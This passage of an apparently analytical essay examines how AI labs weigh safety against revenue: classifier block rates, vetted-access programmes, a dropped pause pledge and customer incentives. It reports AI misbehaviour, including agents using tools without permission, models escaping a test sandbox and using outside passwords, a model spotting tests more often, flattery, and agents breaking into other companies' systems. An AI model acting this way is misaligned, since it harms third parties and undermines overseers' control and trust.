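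A large fall in blocked requests can mean that a classifier has become more precise or that it has become weaker. Suppose users send 1,000 biology requests, of which 870 are about health or schoolwork, 120 are about professional research, and ten come from people who want to cause harm. The old classifier blocks all 1,000, and the new one blocks 150, or 85% fewer. If those 150 include all ten malicious requests, the new classifier is more precise and equally protective. If they include only six, blocks still fall by 85%, but four malicious requests now get through.

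Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. That suggests the new classifier is more precise, although "generally" allows for exceptions and Anthropic ran the check itself.

Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. If these were the only two kinds of block, security accounted for about three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1. Programmers' spending could explain why the security blocks that bothered them fell more than the biology blocks. But a biological weapon could do far more harm than most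 software attacks, which is a good reason to reduce biology blocks more slowly.

### Selling the full model to vetted customers

Both labs also run trusted-access programmes, through which they sell verified customers abilities that they withhold from the public. Organisations that defend computer networks can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and drug companies can apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Approved applicants can use Mythos with safeguards designed for their kind of work.

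OpenAI gave Astra first to organisations in the Daybreak Access programme. It kept the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

These programmes matter for Amodei's argument because they let a lab earn money from a dangerous ability without offering it to everyone. If the lab had to sell an ability to all its users or to none, safety limits could remove the commercial reason to develop it. With vetting, the lab can still make money from drug companies by improving its models' biology skills.

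The restricted models are valuable to drug companies. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body and can be developed into medicines. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15% in typical practice. At those rates, a company that wants ten working binders has to make and test about 20 designs instead of 67 to 100. Outside laboratories validated the results, but Anthropic chose which project to publicise.

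Biologists gained access slowly. When Anthropic offered free or cheap subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, biologists and chemists still had to use its Opus models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company had only just enrolled the first participants in its programme for life sciences professionals. By November it had expanded that programme, but researchers still had to apply for access that programmers could buy immediately.

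A company could also use safety limits as an excuse for the tactic in Mussa and Rosen's theory, making the cheaper version worse to charge more for the best one. Anthropic's prices don't support this suspicion, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The suspicion is more reasonable for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra, though the higher price may also help pay for vetting and monitoring.

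Labs can also offer a dangerous ability through a product that does only one job. Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses, even if they haven't joined the verification programme. They can't direct the model as freely as approved customers can.

OpenAI went further in October, when it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, to ChatGPT subscribers and developers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that Terra is in the highest danger category for cybersecurity under OpenAI's rules. Given the right tools and only a general goal, a model in that category can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra and suggested that companies use Terra to process invoices. Under these rules, a model's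 danger determines which safeguards it needs, and OpenAI can sell the model widely once they are in place.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the dangers of more capable models. Until February 2026, it included a promise to pause development if Anthropic didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

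The reasoning is that if one lab stops, its rivals will still build the same dangerous models, and the lab that stopped will lose its influence. Mowshowitz finds a similar position in Anthropic's prospectus, which says the company won't slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

Customers are part of this reasoning even though the new rule is about competitors. Anthropic's customers move to the newest models so quickly that a long pause would probably drive many of them to other labs. If they couldn't switch so easily, Anthropic would lose much less by pausing. But even a lab with no customers could worry that a less careful rival would get ahead.

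Anthropic replaced the promise with regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety. Quantilus' *AI Safety Promises Are Changing Here's How to Protect Your Organization*, a blog post by a technology vendor, predicted that business customers would demand such documents from other labs too. These documents can help customers choose a supplier, but they don't oblige the supplier to stop training.

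### Whether businesses reward safer models

Businesses have good reasons to want some kinds of safety. They have no use for the flattery that OpenAI accidentally trained into GPT-4o in 2025, and an agent that hides its mistakes can cost them a lot of money. OpenAI presumably expected buyers to care when it said that Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its task and to report what had gone wrong.

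Anthropic's marketing also presents safety as a selling point. A company information sheet for businesses describes Claude as harder to trick into breaking its rules than other leading models, and Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams* quotes a customer praising a "safe, secure, and steerable model". Companies choose testimonials that flatter their products, so these examples are better evidence of what Anthropic wants to be known for than of why customers buy.

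Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies on the design of its new data safeguards, including several of the largest American banks. They mostly asked who would hold their data, who would have the encryption keys and who could read the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes this as feedback from large buyers who had chosen to take part, not a survey of the market. The confidentiality these buyers wanted protects them, but here it conflicted with Anthropic's attempts to detect misuse, which also protect other people.

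Businesses also want agents that work for hours unsupervised and don't give up, but these traits can make the agents more dangerous. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the shelved model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when this could be unsafe. Jain said OpenAI found it hard to train an agent to persist through obstacles without also overstepping its instructions.

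Anthropic measures a similar problem by giving models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately insecure sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to be isolated. A model can complete most of the tasks only by escaping, so a model that follows the rules will fail those tasks. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 was also better at security work than its predecessor, so a model can become more capable and still follow rules more reliably. However, it identified tasks as possible tests more often than earlier models did, so it may behave less carefully in ordinary use.

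How much a business rewards this kind of restraint depends on who pays for the damage when an agent goes too far. Suppose a company gives an agent jobs worth $50 each. A cautious agent finishes 60 out of every 100, and a bolder one finishes 80, which earns the company an extra $1,000. But in one job out of 1,000, the bolder agent breaks into another computer system and causes $20,000 of damage, an average of $2,000 for every 100 jobs. If the company pays for all the damage, it is better off with the cautious agent. If it pays for only a quarter, an average of $500, it is better off with the bolder agent, even though the total damage still exceeds the extra earnings.

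Economists call damage to people outside a transaction an externality. Revenue from customers gives labs little reason to prevent such damage unless the law or bad publicity makes those customers bear the consequences.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and most of the damage was to other companies. Yet by October, Mint described OpenAI as close behind Anthropic in the competition for business. Many companies had evidently kept buying from OpenAI, or started to, after the attack. This is a rough test of how customers respond to safety failures, because they had few leading alternatives with a clean record. Anthropic's models had also entered other organisations' systems without permission.
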